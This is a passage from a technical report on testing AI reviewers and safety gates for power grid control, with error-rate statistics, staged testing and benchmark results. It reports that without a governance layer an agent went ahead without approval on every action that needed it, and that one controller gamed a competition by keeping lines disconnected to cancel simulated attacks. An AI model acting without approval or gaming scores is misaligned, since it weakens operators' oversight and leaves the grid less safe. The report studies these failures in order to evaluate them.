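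Of the 592 rejected requests, 495 were safe. Operators who look into the rejections will find that five out of six were mistakes, and they may start to override the reviewer. Yet the reviewer has cut the share of unsafe actions among those that go ahead from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 3,100. If we ignore delay and the cost of review, the reviewer is worth having if the 97 harms it prevents outweigh the 495 benefits it blocks, which means the average harm must be at least 5.1 times the average benefit. A blackout would easily meet that condition, but a small configuration error that someone can reverse within a minute might not.

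The picture also changes with the share of unsafe requests, even if the reviewer's two error rates stay the same.

| Unsafe share of 10,000 requests | Unsafe actions approved | Requests rejected | Rejections that were right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3 | 509 | 2% | 95% |
| 1% | 3 | 592 | 16% | 95% |
| 10% | 30 | 1,420 | 68% | 95% |
| 50% | 150 | 5,100 | 95% | 96% |

Testers often add extra unsafe requests so that a test has enough of them. In a test where half the requests are unsafe, 95 percent of this reviewer's rejections are right, but that would fall to 16 percent or less in ordinary service, where unsafe requests are rarer. The two error rates carry over to ordinary service only if real requests are about as difficult as the test requests.

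### What a record without failures proves

A reviewer may also make no mistakes at all in a test. If it approves each unsafe request with probability $p$, the chance that it approves none of $n$ independent unsafe requests is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a perfect score would still happen 5 percent of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

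The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

Only unsafe requests count toward $n$. Rafy's gate released none of 421 unsafe proposals, but its true rate of releasing them could still be as high as 0.7 percent, even for proposals of the same kind on the same simulated grid. In the example, only 100 of 10,000 ordinary requests would be unsafe, so the upper bound would be 3 percent even if the reviewer made no mistakes. To show that the rate is below 0.1 percent, a tester needs about 3,000 unsafe requests, or 300,000 ordinary ones.

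The requests also have to be independent. Three thousand requests that are slight variations on 30 grid situations may provide little more evidence than 30 requests. Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, tested a software layer that enforces four safety rules on AI agents working with a digital twin of a transmission grid. The rules held in all 1,416 runs, and enforcing them took 12 to 16 milliseconds. When the team removed the layer, the same model went ahead without approval on every action that should have needed it. If the 1,416 runs were independent, the bound on the rate of rule violations would be 0.2 percent, but benchmark runs often repeat similar tasks. The bound would also not cover approvals that follow every rule but are still bad decisions.

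It can take decades of operation to show that large cascades are rare enough. Suppose an AI system takes 100 actions a day and its owner would accept at most one large cascade in ten years, or one in 365,000 actions. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher, the owner would need about 1.1 million actions without a large cascade, which would take 30 years. One year without a large cascade is consistent with a true rate of three a year.

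A simulator can run a million cases much faster. But if its model has the wrong setting for a protection relay, every run repeats the error, and the bound applies to the model rather than the grid. It is more practical to measure something that happens more often. In the branching model described earlier, the frequency of large cascades depends on the propagation rate, which testers can estimate from small cascades. They can then check whether approved actions raise that rate or use up the stability margin, although extrapolating from small cascades to large ones still relies on the branching model.

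### Testing in stages

No single test covers all of this, so an operator needs several. The order below moves from simulation to real equipment.

| Stage | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Evaluator with a hidden truth | Error rates against an independent model | Faults that both models share |
| 2. Cases near the limits | How small an error changes the decision | Error rates on ordinary requests |
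| 3. Wrong records | Which record errors the reviewer can withstand | How common those errors are |
| 4. Several controllers at once | Conflicts among the controllers in the test | Conflicts with anything left out |
| 5. Long sequences | Gradual loss of margin | Situations outside the simulated period |
| 6. Replay of past incidents | Whether the reviewer would have stopped a known failure | Whether it would stop a new kind |
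| 7. Planted bad requests | How carefully people review during routine work | How carefully they would review if they expected no tests |
| 8. Operation without authority | Delay, data quality and rejections on real requests | What happens when the reviewer's decisions take effect |
| 9. Limited release | Effects on real equipment and staff | Effects at full scale, and rare disasters |

**Simulated tests.** In PowerAgentBench-SS, an agent receives grid data, tools and a limited number of calculations, and a separate evaluator then recalculates its answers. The design includes a sealed version in which the agent cannot access the answers or test cases. In the published pilot, however, the agent's checking tool and the evaluator rely on the same simplified model, so the evaluation is not independent even if the answers are hidden. An evaluator for a gate should use a more detailed physical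 model than the gate does, such as a time-domain simulation if the gate calculates only steady states. The evaluator can take longer than the gate because nobody is waiting for its result.

Hiding the answers to a test does little good if the reviewer has seen the test before. When Rojas and colleagues tested language models on standard test grids, they randomly changed the loads and generator settings because the original versions were probably in the models' training data.

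Testers should next use requests near the limits, because most ordinary requests are too easy. If predictions are usually within 2 MW of the truth and a line can carry 100 MW, a request that would put 60 MW on it barely tests the reviewer. Testers should report error rates separately for each distance from the limit. To test how the reviewer handles wrong records, they change the grid itself and leave the reviewer's data unchanged.

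The number of combinations to test grows quickly with the number of controllers. Ten controllers form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, so testers may have to start with those that act on the same quantity. Reid and colleagues list evaluating systems with several AI agents among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies still need to fill.

Testing a reviewer on long sequences of actions can show whether it looks only at the change each action makes. Suppose a grid's damping ratio starts at 8 percent and must not fall below 5 percent, and each of eight actions lowers the ratio by 0.4 percentage points. A reviewer that rejects only drops of more than 0.5 points would approve all eight, leaving the ratio at 4.8 percent. Testing each action separately from the starting state would not reveal this failure.

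A test that replays a past incident should give the reviewer only the data that were available at the time. It should also include altered versions in which the right decision is different. For example, joining the busbars in 2006 would have been harmless if the line had been lightly loaded. A reviewer that rejects the action in both versions may have recognized the incident without calculating anything.

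Because real unsafe requests are rare, a review process can also be tested with planted ones, which need a separate block so that they can never reach the equipment. At the earlier rate of one unsafe request every 17 shifts, 300 shifts will contain only about 18. Catching all 18 would leave an upper bound of about 15 percent on the miss rate. Planting one request per shift adds 300 more, and catching all of those too would lower the bound to about 1 percent, at least for dangers like the planted ones.

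In the next stage, the reviewer judges real requests while the existing process still makes the decisions, and engineers can study every case where the two disagree. But watching the real grid reveals few unsafe approvals, because an action that violates the N-1 criterion usually does no harm unless another failure follows. In the earlier example, opening a line for ten minutes carried a 1-in-13,000 risk of losing the city, so thousands of such openings could pass without incident. The evaluator therefore still has to simulate the failures that did not occur.

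A limited release then gives the reviewer authority over small, reversible actions in one area. A simulation by Tapia and colleagues suggests that results from this trial may not hold when more controllers take part. The operator should decide beforehand what result would end the trial and repeat the simulated tests whenever the reviewer's software changes.

Bilal and colleagues found comparatively strong published evidence for AI agents that retrieve information and diagnose faults in networks and cloud services, but much less for the later stages, in which agents change settings or run without supervision.

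### What current benchmarks measure

Most benchmarks test the AI system that proposes actions, so they provide little direct evidence about reviewers. They still matter because a gate or an operator may use the scores to determine how far to trust a proposer.

In the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions, controllers run a grid simulated by Grid2Op, a tool from the French transmission operator RTE. The usual measure is the number of time steps before a blackout, according to *Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Fabrizio et al., 2025). *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) reports that number along with average reward and decision time. Grid2Op disconnects lines that stay overloaded, so it can simulate a simple cascade. It calculates a new steady state at each step and does not simulate the oscillations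 in between.

The standard rules allow a controller to change only one substation per step. Fabrizio et al. explain that simultaneous changes could interact unpredictably, so the rule removes a danger that a reviewer of several controllers would have to handle. The 2026 competition instead allows one substation change and one line operation in each of three regions at the same time.

The rollout controller, an entry in that competition, completed 189 of 208 simulated weeks in the final test on a 118-bus grid and scored 64.39. In an earlier phase, it completed 184 weeks but scored 72.93. The score also depends on operating cost and renewable energy, but the developers have not yet established why it fell. The controller chooses each action after simulating the next ten minutes for most candidate actions, rather than using a learned policy.

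Its developers also switched off one component at a time on 764 practice weeks. The complete controller finished 706 of them. Doing nothing finished 152, and one of the controller's components, a published optimizer, finished only 70 when it ran alone. Yet the controller, which simulates the optimizer's proposals before using them, finished only 631 without it. Other components also helped, but this is some evidence that checking can make a poor source of proposals useful.

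Another component shows how a score can reward the wrong thing. The competition simulates attacks on certain lines, but cancels an attack if one of those lines in the same region is already out of service. The controller therefore keeps one of them disconnected in each region. This reduced the number of attacks from 2,378 to 62 and raised the number of completed weeks from 679 to 706. The developers say these numbers measure exposure to attacks, not the ability to withstand them. In a real storm, disconnecting one line would not protect the others, and it would leave the grid with less spare capacity.

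*RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) is a standard set of tasks built on Grid2Op, each lasting a simulated month. In the main results, the best method kept a 14-bus grid running for 99 percent of the month, but only with an added rule that left the grid alone while line loadings were below 95 percent. Without such rules, the best learning method reached 74 percent. On the larger grids, no method exceeded 29 percent. These figures come from at most 48 hours of training and are not comparable with those from the week-long runs in the 2026 competition. RL2Grid also has versions of the tasks that penalize overloads or lost supply. Agents trained with these penalties overloaded lines more severely than the others, probably because they had trouble learning to run the grid at all.

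RL2Grid tests the loss of lines with random outages, which may miss the most important failure. Marchesini and colleagues recommend that future benchmarks test each failure individually, or choose failures that exploit each controller's weaknesses. The "margin" in their results is unused line capacity, not the stability margin.

Some tests of language-model agents that use engineering tools measure only whether the agent completes a calculation. In *GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025), every model succeeded on a 118-bus grid, but a conventional solver did the arithmetic. *PowerBench* (2026) tests whether agents can find and analyze data. The agents do reasonably well on questions about one device but struggle with questions about several, often even when they have found the right evidence.

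Rojas and colleagues built GridDebugAgent on GPT-4o to repair faulty grids. It fully repaired 17 of 39 scenarios and reduced total limit violations from 497 to 237. Its success rate was 62 percent on a 14-bus grid and 23 percent on a 57-bus grid. A version with only one attempt and no simulator repaired 3 of the 39 scenarios.

A repair counts as successful if the power flow calculation finds a solution with every voltage and line loading within its limits. The agent may disconnect customers to achieve this, and doing so does not lower its repair rate. In one successful example, the agent corrected high voltage after a line outage by lowering the voltage settings of two generators. This also lowers the load at which voltage collapses, but the score does not measure that effect or whether the repaired grid could withstand another outage.

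PowerAgentBench-SS does test further outages. Its pilot uses a 39-bus grid with 1,035 possible pairs of line outages, of which an agent may check 80 and report 20. GPT-5.5 found an average of 30 percent of the 20 worst pairs. A simple program that started with the most heavily loaded lines found 52 percent, and random choice found 8 percent. None of the language models used the tool provided for reducing the danger they had found. The pilot covers only line overloads and grid splitting, not voltages or dynamics. It also labels 52 pairs as dangerous, so even a perfect agent limited to reporting 20 would leave out 62 percent of them.

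*PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for dynamic stability, gave agents ten possible short circuits and asked them to pick the three most dangerous, simulate them, and find a remedy. The severity score is 1 if the grid becomes unstable, and otherwise depends on how far voltages go outside their limits and for how long. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 succeeded in all ten runs, Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 in nine, Haiku 4.5 in seven, and a small Qwen model in none. Ten successes in ten runs are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 26 percent.

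One of the ten short circuits made the grid unstable. The possible remedies were to install synchronous condensers, spinning machines that support the voltage, at one or more of three locations. Condensers at two of the locations, even together, left the grid unstable, and every remedy that worked included the third. A stability-based reviewer should detect this kind of difference. But the test covered only ten short circuits, and the prompt told the agents which steps to follow. The models date from June 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

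*SREGym* tests agents on realistic cloud-service failures in a live environment, and its developers plan to add more kinds of failure and more varied background noise. They also observed that a restart can clear an alert without fixing the defect, so the evaluator in any such benchmark has to check the defect itself. To test stability, it would also have to check whether the repaired service could recover from another surge.

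| Benchmark | Further failures | Dynamic stability | Size of cascades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid2Op competition, 2026 | Simulated attacks and planned outages | No | No, only their effect on survival and cost |
| RL2Grid | Planned and random outages | No | Partly: one version counts lines lost to overload |
| GridDebugAgent | Only as the starting problem | No | No |
| PowerAgentBench-SS | All pairs of line outages | No | No |
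| PowerAgentBench-Dyn | Ten short circuits | Yes | No |

### Comparing indicator-based and stability-based review

None of these benchmarks shows whether a reviewer that examines stability makes better decisions than one that examines indicators. The nine-bus experiment by Papadopoulos and colleagues comes closest among the studies described so far, but it compared controllers rather than reviewers, and it scored them all on a measure that included damping itself.

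A fair comparison would give the same requests to three reviewers:

- The indicator reviewer checks line flows and voltages, now and after any single failure.
- The stability reviewer makes the same checks and also calculates damping and the margin to voltage collapse.
- The cautious reviewer makes only the indicator checks, but with tighter limits.

The test includes the cautious reviewer because any extra check blocks more actions. If the stability reviewer approved fewer unsafe actions only because it rejected more actions of every kind, tighter limits would achieve the same result with less effort. The testers should therefore use a separate set of requests to adjust all three reviewers until each rejects 5 percent of the safe requests.

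To decide which actions are unsafe, the evaluator could simulate the grid with and without each action, under the same 200 disturbances, and add up the electricity that customers would lose. An action is unsafe if it increases the expected loss by more than a set amount. If "unsafe" instead meant leaving too little damping, the stability reviewer would score best by definition. Testing 2,000 requests takes 800,000 simulations. At 80 seconds each, as in the earlier example of a large grid, they would take a thousand processors about 18 hours. Following slow cascades would take longer.

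The testers should publish the definition of an unsafe action, the list of disturbances and the main outcome before they see any results. Severity-weighted error would be a sensible main outcome, with the unsafe-approval rate, delay, losses from blocked actions and size of cascades reported alongside it. All three reviewers should face the same deadline, because a stability study is not useful if it finishes after the decision is due.

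The reviewers see the same requests, so the cases where they disagree are the most informative. Suppose that out of 1,000 unsafe requests, the indicator reviewer alone approves 50, the stability reviewer alone approves 25, and both approve another 10. If the two were equally good, each of the 75 disagreements would be equally likely to go either way, and a split this uneven would occur less than 1 percent of the time. The evaluation of the rollout controller used the same kind of paired test to judge the controller's components.

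The testers should also say in advance what would count against stability-based review. If the cautious reviewer did equally well, operators could tighten their limits and skip the extra studies. If the stability reviewer did better only on requests planned a day ahead, operators could use it for those requests and rely on pre-approved envelopes for faster actions.
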